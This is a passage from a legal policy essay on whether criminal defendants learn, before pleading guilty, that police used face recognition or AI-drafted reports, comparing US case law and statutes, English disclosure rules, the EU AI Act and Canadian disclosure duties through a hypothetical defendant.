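Then the prosecution discloses that the police found the defendant by running a face search on a blurred image, that the match was weak, and that the only witness picked him from a lineup afterwards. His lawyer now puts the chance of conviction at 25%, which lowers the expected sentence to two and a half years, less than the three years offered. On this reasoning, he should refuse the offer whenever the chance of conviction is below 30%, since 30% of ten years is three years.

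Hale, by contrast, was offered two years and faces up to twelve, so a trial would look better only if his chance of conviction fell below about 17%. If the candidate list reduced that chance from 60% to 25%, his expected sentence at trial would still be three years, and he might sensibly plead guilty even with full disclosure and a weak case against him. The list would still help his lawyer bargain, and a prosecutor who saw it might offer a shorter sentence or drop the charge. Some of the benefit of disclosure would therefore appear as shorter sentences and dismissals, so counting only acquittals would understate that benefit.

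Lawyers seem to reason roughly like this. In *An Explicit Test of Plea Bargaining in the "Shadow of the Trial"*, Shawn Bushway, Allison Redlich and Robert Norris (2014) gave a hypothetical case to 378 prosecutors, 835 defence lawyers and 372 judges, and randomly varied the information each received. They asked for the probability of conviction, the likely sentence after trial and an acceptable plea. The prosecutors' and defence lawyers' answers broadly followed the expected-sentence model, but the judges' answers did not. This supports the idea that a lawyer who learns of a weakness will want a better offer, although the lawyers were responding to a written case and had no real client waiting in jail.

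Other considerations also affect whether defendants plead guilty. A man who cannot risk ten years away from his children may accept a guaranteed three-year sentence, and someone jailed on a minor charge may plead guilty to go home. But Avishalom Tor and colleagues (2010), in *Fairness and the Willingness to Accept Plea Bargain Offers*, found that people who imagined themselves innocent were less willing to accept an offer than people who imagined themselves guilty.

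People who are less willing to take a plea deal may still take one. In *The Innocent Defendant's Dilemma*, Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins (2013) ran a logic test in which an undercover helper tempted some students to cheat. They then accused all 76 students of cheating. Each student could admit it and lose the payment for taking part, or go before an academic review board and risk a heavier penalty. Of the 37 who had cheated, 33 took the deal, but so did 22 of the 39 who had not. The stakes were far lower than prison, and the experiment did not vary the strength of the evidence, so it does not show how many of those 22 would have refused the deal if they had learned that the accusation was weak. None of these three experiments tested what happens when a defendant learns about a face search.

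Dervan later co-chaired an American Bar Association task force on plea bargaining. Its 14 recommendations include giving defendants access to discovery before they plead guilty, according to NPR Illinois (2023). NPR Illinois also reports that an Innocence Project database of exonerations includes dozens of people who pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit.

### What prosecutors may withhold under Ruiz

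The Constitution guarantees much less than the task force wanted. Immigration agents found 30 kilograms of marijuana in Angela Ruiz's luggage, and federal prosecutors in southern California offered her their standard "fast track" deal. If she gave up indictment, trial and appeal, they would recommend a sentence range six months lower than the usual 18 to 24 months. She also had to give up her right to impeachment information, which damages a witness's credibility, and to information supporting an affirmative defence such as entrapment. She refused, so the prosecutors withdrew the offer. Ruiz then pleaded guilty without an agreement and asked the judge for the same reduction.

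The federal appeals court for the western states sided with Ruiz, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), holding that prosecutors do not have to disclose even material impeachment information before a plea agreement. Justice Stephen Breyer gave three reasons in the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

Breyer first reasoned that impeachment information makes a trial fair, and a defendant who pleads guilty gives up the trial. The plea must be voluntary, and the defendant must understand its likely consequences, but a choice can be voluntary even if more information would have made it wiser. Whether impeachment information helps a defendant depends on what that person already knows about the prosecution's case.

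He also found little support for the lower court's rule in earlier decisions. Courts had long accepted guilty pleas from people who misjudged the evidence against them.

Finally, he weighed the benefit of disclosure against its drawbacks. He thought the benefit was small, partly because under the agreement the government would give Ruiz any known information establishing her innocence. He saw potentially serious drawbacks: early disclosure might disrupt investigations and expose witnesses to harm, and the extra preparation would use up the resources that plea bargains save. The government might have to stop relying on pleas in 90% or more of federal cases.

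Breyer's first reason is weaker when a defendant does not know about part of the investigation. A defendant who overestimates a witness has misjudged a risk he could see, but Hale has never heard of the search, so he cannot allow for its effect on the clerk's choice. The promise to disclose information establishing innocence would not help him either, because it covers only known information, and a list of lookalikes raises doubt without proving innocence.

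Hale's position also depends on how a court classifies the candidate list. A court could treat it as impeachment information because it gives a reason to distrust the clerk, and *Ruiz* allows prosecutors to withhold such information until after a plea. The court could also treat the list as exculpatory (tending to clear Hale) because it identifies other possible robbers. The New Jersey Supreme Court recognised both uses in *Miles*, but that case had not ended in a plea.

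### The disagreement over exculpatory evidence

In its *Brief for the United States*, the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a defendant has a right to any material exculpatory information before pleading guilty. The Court decided this only for impeachment information and information about affirmative defences, and the regional federal appeals courts have disagreed about the rest ever since. *Brady Rights in a System of Pleas* (Falk, 2025) sets out their positions.

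| Federal appeals court | Does the Brady duty cover exculpatory evidence before a plea? | How firm the position is |
|---|---|---|
| First (New England) | No | Treats *Brady* as a right to a fair trial |
| Fourth (Maryland to South Carolina) | Probably not | Suggested in a footnote and later discussion |
| Fifth (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | No | Has repeated the position in several cases |
| Seventh (Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin) | Probably | Has suggested it but never decided a case on it |
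| Tenth (Colorado and nearby states) | Yes | Decided in an unpublished case that does not bind later courts |
| Ninth (western states) | Unsettled | Falk predicts yes; trial judges disagree |

In the Tenth Circuit's case, a man accepted a plea agreement on the day jury selection was due to begin, without knowing that his co-defendant had accepted responsibility. In the Ninth Circuit, the argument for disclosure starts with a 1995 decision, which reasoned that prosecutors might otherwise withhold evidence to obtain pleas. A concurring judge in that circuit's *United States v. Floyd Harshman* (2021) left for a future case the question of how much of that approach remains after *Ruiz*.

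The Fourth Circuit reasoned in 2010 that a guilty plea almost eliminates the danger of convicting an innocent person. Dervan and Edkins's experiment, the exonerations and *Alvarez v. City of Brownsville* give good reason to doubt that. George Alvarez pleaded guilty to assaulting a police officer, and videos of the incident surfaced later, during an unrelated lawsuit. Texas's highest criminal court declared him "actually innocent". He sued the city for failing to disclose the videos, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in 2018 that he had no established right to them before his plea. NACDL's *Alvarez v. City of Brownsville amicus* had argued that a system built on pleas makes disclosure during bargaining essential.

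Troy Mansfield's case tested the rule again. He alleged that Texas prosecutors had lied to his lawyer during plea talks, and blamed a county policy of keeping files closed to the defence. The Fifth Circuit (2022) ruled for the county. His *Petition for certiorari* (2022) asked the Supreme Court to require prosecutors to disclose exculpatory evidence, or at least evidence of factual innocence, during plea negotiations. The Court declined to hear the case, as it had with Alvarez's. State courts do not have to follow the federal appeals court for their region, so Hale's rights would depend on what his state's courts and legislature had decided.

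### When an omission makes a plea involuntary

Defendants can also make an argument that does not require a Brady violation. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Garrett* (2025), police had watched Dashawn Garrett sell drugs to informants but believed he was a man named Gregory McDuffie. One informant had identified McDuffie from a photograph and never corrected the mistake, even after buying drugs from Garrett face to face. A second informant was new, had been paid, and never identified Garrett. Prosecutors told the trial court about only one informant.

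Garrett knew about the mistaken identity and asked the judge to suppress the evidence. While his request was pending, the prosecution sent the defence 775 pages. Notes in the margins of one or two pages contained the important facts about the informants. Garrett withdrew his request, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to twenty years. His co-defendant's lawyer took months to find the notes, and the government then dropped the charges against the co-defendant.

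The appeals court set Garrett's plea aside by two votes to one. The majority held that a plea is involuntary if egregious government misconduct came before it and a reasonable defendant who knew the truth would probably have refused to plead. That test could apply to software. If police credited a witness with an identification that a face search had made, as The Washington Post found in some arrest reports, a judge might well call that a misrepresentation. Hale would have more difficulty, because his detective wrote only true sentences and a court could regard the omission as ordinary. Hale also has nobody to find the search for him, whereas Garrett benefited from a co-defendant whose lawyer kept reading.

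Some states require disclosure early enough to avoid such disputes. New York is the clearest example. It sets deadlines for disclosure before a plea offer expires, and prosecutors cannot make an offer conditional on the defendant waiving them. In Texas, both sides must acknowledge what the prosecution has disclosed before a judge accepts a guilty plea.

New York's statute also provides a remedy when prosecutors miss the deadline. If the late disclosure affected the defendant's decision about a plea offer and the prosecutor will not renew the offer, the judge must normally exclude the undisclosed material from the trial. That gives prosecutors a reason to disclose a laboratory report on time. A software lead would not be introduced at trial anyway, so the judge would have to use another of the statute's sanctions.

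### The case against early disclosure

Some of Breyer's worries apply to software leads. Prosecutors would need to ask the police about every search and alert, collect the records and check them before making an offer, and most defendants would still plead guilty, many with good reason. If police found the stolen till drawer and the knife in Hale's flat, little in the candidate list could change his lawyer's advice. Disclosure can also strengthen the case for a plea, for instance by showing that phone records independently place the defendant at the scene.

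Even a small drop in guilty pleas could strain the courts. If 2% of the people who pleaded guilty to felonies in North Carolina had insisted on a trial, the number of trials would have roughly doubled, from about 500 to about 1,000. Some of those cases would have ended in dismissals or better plea offers, but prosecutors would still have had to prepare them all for trial. Delay also hurts defendants, and Jin and Salehi heard about clients who stayed in jail while their lawyers waited for the government to answer requests for information.

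Disclosing the use of an informant usually puts witnesses in more danger than disclosing a face search. A candidate list does not normally reveal who is cooperating with police, and the clerk's role is already obvious to Hale. But the list names nineteen people who may have nothing to do with the robbery, and a defendant might harass or publicly accuse one of them. A judge could let the lawyer see the names but bar her from sharing them. Protecting police methods is a better reason to withhold the exact positions of gunshot sensors than to conceal that police received an alert.

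Burden is also a weaker objection to disclosing records of the search itself than to disclosing everything about the software. Police can quickly copy the probe image, the candidate list and the analyst's notes if they kept them. Source code and validation studies can take months to obtain, and a defendant in jail may reasonably prefer to plead guilty without them. New York lets defendants waive the disclosure deadline, so a defendant can still accept a plea offer that would release them that day.

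## Laws that apply when a tool is used

Prosecutors in Maryland must tell the defence when police have run a face recognition search, even if nobody will mention it in court. Several other laws also apply before either side offers evidence. Some apply when police run a program, some when someone uses AI to help write a report, and some whenever police hold material relevant to a case. These laws apply early enough to matter to someone like Thomas Hale, but many give defendants no rights they can enforce.

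### Maryland's disclosure duty

Since October 1, 2024, Maryland's statute, published in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Procedure* (2024), has required prosecutors to disclose "whether facial recognition technology has been used in an investigation relevant to" a criminal case. They must also name each system, name and describe the databases searched, and provide all results "that led to further investigative action".

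If Hale's case had arisen in Maryland, his lawyer should have learned of the search without asking, but she might not have received the whole candidate list. The detective pursued only the third face, so a prosecutor could argue that the other nineteen results led to no action. The defence could answer that "that led to" describes the search as a whole, and the grammar allows either reading. The statute also doesn't mention the probe image, the scores or the analyst's notes, which the New Jersey Supreme Court covered in *Miles*. A Maryland lawyer would have to seek those under the ordinary discovery rules, which also set the timing because the statute has no deadline tied to a plea offer.

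Police may run searches only to investigate listed crimes, including violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, stalking and some weapons offences. Hale's robbery would qualify. Lamont Geiger's purchase of tyres with a stolen card number probably would not, although the list ends with a loose category for circumstances that pose a "substantial and ongoing threat" to public safety or national security. Police may not search with a sketch. They may normally use only driver's licence and mug shot databases, but they can use another if they have an agreement with its owner about how it collects images.

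A trained person must independently verify a result before police use it for any purpose. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Final Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2024) assigns this to someone authorised to use the technology. The check is useful against carelessness, but it relies on the same resemblance as the search. Police also must not tell a witness before a lineup that software picked the suspect, but the clerk in Hale's case could still confuse two similar men without knowing about the software.

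### Why a ban at trial can leave a lead untouched

Maryland generally bars face recognition results from criminal proceedings. The exceptions are warrant applications and preliminary hearings, where a result can help show probable cause but cannot be the only basis for it.

This sounds strict, but it would have changed little in Hale's case:

1. The analyst runs the search. Nobody has introduced anything in a proceeding, so the ban does not apply.
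2. The detective puts Hale in a lineup. The ban still does not apply.
3. The detective asks for a warrant and relies on the clerk's choice. The statute would let him mention the search but does not require him to.
4. At trial, the clerk identifies Hale. The ban keeps out the candidate list, which the prosecutor had never planned to offer.

The ban could even hurt the defence, because it provides that results "may not be introduced" without specifying by whom. Read literally, it would stop Hale's lawyer from showing the jury that the program ranked two other men above him. Elsewhere in the same statute, the legislature limited what may be introduced "by the State", so it knew how to restrict only the prosecution. A court might still let her use the list because the Constitution protects a defendant's right to present a defence.

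The corroboration rule is also odd. It lets a match support probable cause only alongside "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification", but if the other evidence already establishes probable cause, the match adds nothing. On this reading, police can use a face search to find leads but never to make up for insufficient evidence in a warrant application. That is a sensible rule, if it is what the legislature meant.

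The outcome then depends on what counts as independent. The statute does not define the word, so a judge could decide either way. A prosecutor could call the lineup independent because the clerk is a separate person with his own memory. But the detective obtained the clerk's choice by showing him the software's candidate, and the experiments on lookalikes are a good reason not to treat that choice as independent.

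Maryland's strongest remedy, which is separate from the ban at trial, applies when police break the rules on how they may search. The State then generally cannot introduce the result or "all other evidence subsequently derived from the result". If the analyst had searched with a sketch, or nobody had verified the result, Hale's lawyer could ask the judge to exclude the clerk's lineup identification because it came from an unlawful search. The statute lets the State try to save some derived evidence under the usual exceptions to the exclusionary rule, but only for certain violations, and only for warrants and preliminary hearings.

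The exclusion rule covers breaches of the section on searches, and the disclosure duty is in a different section. A prosecutor who hides a lawful search therefore faces only the ordinary penalties for discovery violations. Those penalties can be serious, as the reversal of Craig Johnson's conviction showed, but they apply only if someone finds out about the violation.

Two other provisions could help with that. Anyone may sue a police agency to make it comply with the statute, though the provision does not mention damages. Agencies must also audit themselves every year, and the public defender can request the results and the underlying records. A public defender's office could compare those records with its own case files to find clients who never heard about a search. Private defence lawyers can make the same request only if an official listed in the statute designates them.

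Washington State also requires agencies to disclose the use of face recognition to a criminal defendant "in a timely manner prior to trial". That deadline works for a defendant who goes to trial, but disclosure could come too late for one who pleads guilty early, as Hale did three weeks after his arrest.

### Kentucky's policy requirement

Kentucky's law applies even earlier than Maryland's. Under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Working group on facial recognition technology*, in force since July 2022, an agency "shall have a use policy in place prior to using the technology". It must file the policy with the state's Justice and Public Safety Cabinet within 30 days of adopting it.

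The statute requires a policy but leaves most of its contents to others. It directed a working group to write a model policy and specified what it had to cover. The group represented police chiefs, sheriffs, cities, counties and the state's police training department, and had no seat for a defence lawyer.

Under the resulting policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's *Facial Recognition Model Policy* (2023), a search result is only an investigative lead and "does not establish probable cause." An officer must use other evidence to establish that the person committed the crime. Two trained examiners compare the faces separately, and a supervisor reviews their work in writing. The agency keeps the probe image, a description of any edits, a summary of the results and the best candidate image.

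Those records would be much better than Hale's file, but they might not include the other nineteen faces. The model requires only the best candidate and a summary of the results, which could be one line long. A defence lawyer who wanted to know who else resembled the robber might find that nobody had kept the pictures.

The legislature also told the group to specify a minimum accuracy standard. The model policy has "[INSERT % HERE]" in place of a percentage. Minutes from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet (2023) show that the group added the sentence with this placeholder while revising its draft. The model ends with a disclaimer that the law does not require agencies to adopt it. An agency needs a policy, but the statute does not clearly require that policy to match the model.

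A template on the Kentucky League of Cities website, revised in May 2025, shows how corroboration can add little in practice. It repeats that a match does not establish probable cause, then lists what may corroborate one: fingerprint comparison, witness interviews and "eyewitness identification procedures". Unlike fingerprints, a lineup depends on the same resemblance that produced the match. Hale's detective could therefore find a lookalike through a search, show him to the clerk and satisfy the template. The template also tells officers to check whether the person was in custody or dead at the time of the crime, which is a better test than another comparison of faces.

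The Kentucky statute does not require anyone to tell defendants about a search, and it provides no court remedy. The index for the original version of the Kentucky General Assembly's *Senate Bill 176* includes the inadmissibility of evidence that police acquired in violation of the statute, but the enacted text has no such rule.

### Laws on AI-drafted reports

California and Utah regulate police reports that AI helps to write. Disclosure is easier here than with face recognition, because the prosecutor and the defence lawyer will usually read the report anyway. If the law requires a notice on the report, nobody has to remember to disclose the use of AI separately.

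California enacted SB 524 in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). The law, published by Public.Law as *Penal Code section 13663*, covers an official police report "generated using artificial intelligence either fully or partially". Each agency must have a policy requiring such a report to name the program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and what footage the program used.

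The draft matters most, because a defence lawyer can compare it with the final report and see every sentence the officer added, deleted or left alone. EFF found that Axon's product did not keep drafts, and an agency in California could not rely on that design.

The statute also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement. This probably protects officers from blame for a sentence only the program wrote, which seems fair. It doesn't stop a lawyer from asking why an officer signed a report that still contained it.

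SB 524 begins with a broad definition of AI but then refers to systems that draft narratives from camera footage or an officer's dictation, so an officer who typed rough notes into a general chatbot could argue that the statute does not apply. The statute gives the defence no separate right to see the draft, so the defence has to obtain it through discovery. It also sets no penalty for an agency that deletes the draft. The head of the California Public Defenders Association said in the sponsoring senator's press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth".

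Utah's law applies more widely but imposes weaker duties. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers a "police report or other law enforcement record" created wholly or partly with generative AI. That would include notes typed into a chatbot and perhaps a warrant affidavit. The record must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read it for accuracy.

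Utah does not require agencies to keep the AI's draft of a report, so a defence lawyer can learn that AI helped with the report but may not be able to find out which parts it wrote. The only consequence the law mentions for breaking an agency's policy is possible discipline by the agency's head. A bill to amend the law passed the state Senate 28–0 in February 2026 but did not pass the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

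### Federal bills on forensic software

Members of Congress have proposed a single law that would cover many tools. Its scope depends on the meaning of "evidence", which the bills do not define.

The U.S. Congress' *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024) would have covered software that uses an automated process "to process, analyze, or interpret evidence". This definition concerns what goes into the program, so the search that produced Hale's candidate list seems to qualify, even though nobody would ever offer the list in court. The detective put in a still from the robbery, which is evidence in any ordinary sense. It could count even if evidence means only what a party offers in court, because the prosecutor might well show the footage to the jury.

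The 2021 version of the bill supports this reading. *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2021* (The Lobby News, 2021) summarizes it as covering software that assesses evidence "in a criminal investigation", with face recognition as the example. But the sponsor's office described the 2024 bill as covering software used to interpret evidence "in criminal proceedings" (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2024), which could exclude a search that police ran before there was a case.

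A definition based on inputs would cover a program that sorts messages from a seized phone, and probably one that drafts a report from body-camera audio. It fits gunshot detection less well, because when a microphone picks up a bang, there may be no crime and so no evidence to analyse. It fits patrol prediction even less well, because patrol prediction uses records of past crimes to forecast new ones.

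The 2024 bill would have required prosecutors to give defendants the results of the analysis, a working copy of the software and its source code. Companies could not have withheld relevant evidence by claiming trade secrets. Federal agencies could have used only software that had gone through a government testing programme. The testing requirement would have applied to any use of the software, including to generate leads.

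The bill's main court sanction would have made software results inadmissible if the developer had not submitted the program for testing. It would not have affected a prosecutor who planned to offer only the clerk's testimony. Neither bill became law, and AGORA's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024* (2024) lists the later one as defunct.

### The "principal basis" test for federal agencies

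In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21, a rule that federal agencies already work under. The memorandum does not mention evidence. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

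OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact. In law enforcement, these include identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime, face recognition, digital forensics, tracking vehicles in public and detecting weapons or violent activity. The list covers most of the tools in this field, but not programs that draft reports. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use is not high-impact, and it must normally publish a summary.

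For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its effects in writing, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. If the agency does not, it must stop using the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, and limited pilot programmes are exempt.

The "principal basis" test is hard to apply because the result depends on which decision is examined. Suppose a federal agent had run Hale's search. The search was almost the whole reason for putting him in the lineup, so it was a principal basis for that decision. But an agency could argue that the decision with legal effect was the arrest, and that the agent based the arrest on the clerk's identification. Under a footnote in the memorandum, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without its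 output being a principal basis for the final action, which leaves room for this kind of argument. OMB recognises elsewhere that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, but the mandatory practices depend on the narrower "principal basis" test.

The most detailed official reading of the phrase "principal basis" concerns hiring, not policing. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, advises agencies that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", so a manager's signature does not settle whether the AI's output was a principal basis. The AI's summary is generally not a principal basis if the manager examines the applicant's documents and reaches an independent judgment, but it is if the manager merely approves what the AI produced.

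That reading, applied to an arrest, would favour an agent who had found the suspect's fingerprints at the scene and count against one who had only glanced at two photographs. It does not settle the case of a witness who picks the software's candidate, because the witness's judgment is sincere but the software may have caused it. Kupor's guidance also does not bind anyone applying the memorandum to police work.

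M-25-21 does not require agencies to disclose even a high-impact search to the defendant. Agencies must offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and they can use existing procedures to do so. The memorandum does not apply to state or local police, or to the parts of federal agencies that belong to the intelligence community.

### England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 shows that a statute can cover investigative leads as well as evidence. It defines a forensic science activity as one that applies scientific methods for certain purposes, including the "detection or investigation of crime" and, separately, the preparation, analysis or presentation of evidence. Work that only helps police find a suspect can therefore fall within the Act even if no court hears about it.

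The regulator's code of practice, in force since October 2023, sets out which activities within this definition must meet its standards. A face search might count as an application of scientific methods, but the code's requirements would apply only if the code also covered that activity.

The regulator can investigate work that creates a substantial risk of harming an investigation or prejudicing a case, and can order the person responsible to stop until they fix the problem. If they refuse, the regulator can seek an injunction. Breaking the code is not in itself a crime or grounds for a lawsuit, but a court may take it into account. Because the regulator does not represent defendants or decide their cases, this system is better suited to correcting a laboratory's faulty method than to helping a defendant obtain a single candidate list.

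Hale would get more help from the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 and its code for police. Investigators must record and keep relevant material, even if the prosecution does not intend to use it. Material is relevant if it appears to have some bearing on the offence, the people under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it is "incapable of having any impact on the case". A candidate list of possible robbers easily meets that test, and police must list such material for the prosecutor.

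The prosecutor must then disclose anything that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence. Unlike the Brady duty, this duty would not require Hale to show that the list would probably have changed a verdict. Courts can order disclosure, and an appeal court can quash a conviction if a failure to disclose made it unsafe.

The timing of disclosure is a weakness here too. In the magistrates' courts, which deal with less serious cases, the statutory duty to disclose begins only when the accused pleads not guilty. Before that, prosecutors have a more limited common-law duty, so someone who pleads guilty at the first hearing may never see the list of unused material.

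Software also affects how police carry out this duty. The Attorney General's guidelines on disclosure allow investigators who cannot read everything on a large set of devices to use search terms and other analytical tools, if they record what they did. In 2025, Jonathan Fisher KC's independent review of disclosure for the government recommended a protocol for using AI in this work. A program used to find disclosable messages can miss one without the officer who signs the list knowing. The defence can then challenge little except the record of how police searched.

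### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what their makers intend them to do, so its requirements do not depend on a trial. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. The law enforcement entries cover systems that police or their agents use to:

- assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- act as polygraphs or similar tools;
- evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution;
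- assess someone's risk of offending or reoffending, or their personality or past criminal behaviour;
- profile people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

The entry covers investigations, so "evidence" here includes more than material offered to a court. A separate entry covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face from a security camera with a database.

All the law enforcement entries except those on evidence and polygraphs refer directly to judgments about individual people. A map used to send a patrol to a certain block does not obviously fit any of them, nor does a gunshot alert. The list also does not include drafting police reports. A program that ranks phone messages by relevance is a borderline case, since relevance is not the same as reliability.

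Article 6(3) then exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform only a "preparatory task" to an assessment. This sounds like an investigative lead, and a vendor could argue that a candidate list is only preparation for a human examiner's assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would make that argument hard to win. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft requires all the exemptions to be read narrowly because the Act protects fundamental rights. Cuatrecasas, another firm, reports that a system gets no exemption if it is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It is hard to deny that a candidate list has such influence, because it determines whom the examiner considers.

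Still, according to William Fry, the company that makes a system first assesses for itself whether the system is exempt, and a system that profiles people can never qualify. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that companies must still register exempt systems in an EU database, though with less information than before. For law enforcement systems, that part of the database is not public, so a defence lawyer could not look up whether a vendor had exempted its own product.

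Article 26(10) requires police to ensure that each face search is "documented in the relevant police file", which would have changed Hale's case. Police must also obtain approval, before the search or within 48 hours, when they use the technology to look for a particular suspect or convicted person. The approval must come from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. Police do not need approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. Hale's search was of that kind, so it would have needed no approval, but the detective would have had to record it in the file.

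The Act makes the record of a search in the police file available to regulators on request, but a defendant's access to it depends on national procedure and a separate EU directive about information in criminal cases. In countries where the defence can read the investigative file, a note of the search gives a lawyer a reason to ask for the candidate list, a reason Hale's lawyer never had.

Article 26(10) also forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the output of a face search. The corroboration problem arises here too, because the text does not require the additional information to be independent of the search result. The clerk's choice would therefore mean that the detective had not relied solely on the software.

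None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The change took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for the uses in Annex III. Systems already on the market may have longer, and the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

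Some prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They ban using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, which would rule out the crudest heat lists. They also ban using AI to build a face database by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.

### Ontario

In Ontario, the main protection before trial comes from the Canadian constitution. In *R. v. Stinchcombe* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada held that prosecutors must disclose all relevant information in their possession, whether it helps or hurts the accused and whether or not they plan to use it. The defence should receive it before the accused has to enter a plea. In *R. v. McNeil* (2009), the court added that police must give prosecutors all material relating to their investigation of the accused.

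That combination would be better for Hale than the law in most US states. The duty has no exception for leads, and a candidate list is plainly relevant to a case that depends on one eyewitness, so his lawyer should see it before advising him on the offer.

Disclosure rules still leave a gap before charges. They do not determine whether police should have bought a program, tested it or used it on a poor image, and someone whom police stop and release has no prosecution file to read. Disclosure before a plea also comes after the prosecutor has decided on the charge, and Fritsch's paper for the Law Commission of Ontario warned that police information could influence that decision, among others.

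Local rules can cover part of that earlier period. In 2022, the Toronto Police Services Board, the civilian body that oversees the city's police, adopted a policy that sorts AI tools by risk and requires the board's approval before police deploy the higher-risk ones. The board's oversight is triggered by the decision to adopt a tool and does not give a defendant a way to challenge a particular search.

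### How the triggers compare

The table shows how each law would treat a search like Hale's, where police use the result only as a lead. For the two laws on reports, it instead shows how they treat an AI-drafted report.

| Law | Trigger | Would the defence learn of the use? | Enforcement or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland statute | Police use face recognition in a relevant investigation | Yes | Discovery sanctions; exclusion if the search itself was unlawful; suit to compel compliance |
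| Kentucky statute | An agency plans to use face recognition | Not under this statute | None for a defendant |
| California SB 524 | AI writes all or part of a police report | Yes, from the report | No specific penalty |
| Utah SB 180 | Generative AI helps to create a police record | Yes, from the record | Possible staff discipline |
| 2024 federal bill (not enacted) | Software processes, analyses or interprets evidence | Probably | Exclusion of untested results |
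| M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Not under the memorandum | The agency must stop non-compliant use |
| Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 | Scientific methods used to investigate crime, if the code covers the activity | Not under this Act | Regulator's orders and injunctions |
| Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 | Police hold relevant material | Usually, if the case is contested | Court order; possible appeal |
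| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Police use a high-risk system | Depends on access to the police file | Regulators and national penalties |
| Canadian constitutional disclosure | The prosecution holds relevant information | Yes, before a plea | Court order, a new trial or an end to the case |

Some of the laws that would require Hale to be told about the search do not mention software. England's disclosure code and Canada's constitutional rule apply to relevant material, so they can cover tools invented after they were written. Their weakness is that an officer has to recognise a search result as relevant. Maryland's law removes that judgment for face recognition, but it does not cover gunshot alerts or ranked messages.

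### Evidence of compliance

A statute's text shows what the law covers but not what police and prosecutors do. Very few records show whether anyone follows these laws, and most of those come from the agencies themselves.

Maryland's annual reports are among the better ones. The Montgomery County Police Department's *MCPD 2025 Facial Recognition Annual Data Report* lists 71 searches, which produced 26 leads. Robbery accounted for 29 of the searches and homicide for 17. The department reports no unauthorised use. The county includes Rockville, where police arrested Craig Johnson in 2023 after a facial recognition search that prosecutors could barely document.

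Readers can use the report to check some searches against the statute. Two searches were for drug offences, and the only drug crime on the statute's list is importing fentanyl or a similar drug. They may have been lawful under that item or under the category for serious public threats, but the report gives no explanation. It also lists the person's race as unknown for 18 of the 26 leads, so it is little help in determining whether the searches affected one group more than others.

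More importantly, it does not show how many of the 26 leads ended in charges, or whether prosecutors told those defendants about the search. The statute does not require agencies to publish this information, so a department can fully meet its reporting duty without anyone outside it knowing whether the disclosure duty works.

Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested two years after Kentucky began requiring policies, and the detective's department had one that treated matches only as leads. If Osorio's allegations are true, the detective ignored it. Osorio's lawsuit relies on the Fourth Amendment because Kentucky's statute gives him no claim.

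Police can also neglect older and broader duties. In *Making It Fair* (2017), the inspectorates for police and prosecutors in England and Wales found that police were routinely poor at listing unused material, more than twenty years after Parliament passed the 1996 Act. The inspectors could tell because they opened case files and compared them with what police had listed. Maryland's public defender has the legal right to make a similar comparison for face searches.

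## What a rule would have to cover to close the gap

Thomas Hale's lawyer needed to know about the face search before she advised him on the plea offer, three weeks after his arrest. Whether a rule would have told her in time depends mostly on its trigger. Existing laws and proposals suggest five:

1. A party offers the output at trial.
2. The output is favourable to the defence and material to the outcome.
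3. The output is relevant to the case.
4. The output is a principal basis for a decision that affects someone.
5. Police or prosecutors use the tool at any point in investigating, charging or negotiating a plea.

The table applies each trigger to six situations in which prosecutors offer only the evidence that came later, such as a witness's choice or a pistol.

| Situation | Offered at trial | Favourable and material | Relevant | Principal basis | Any use |
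|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search, then a lineup | No | Perhaps | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Match omitted from a warrant affidavit | No | Perhaps | Yes | Depends on the other evidence | Yes |
| Match supplied by a private business | No | Perhaps | Yes, if police know of it | Yes, if police act on it alone | Depends on the meaning of "use" |
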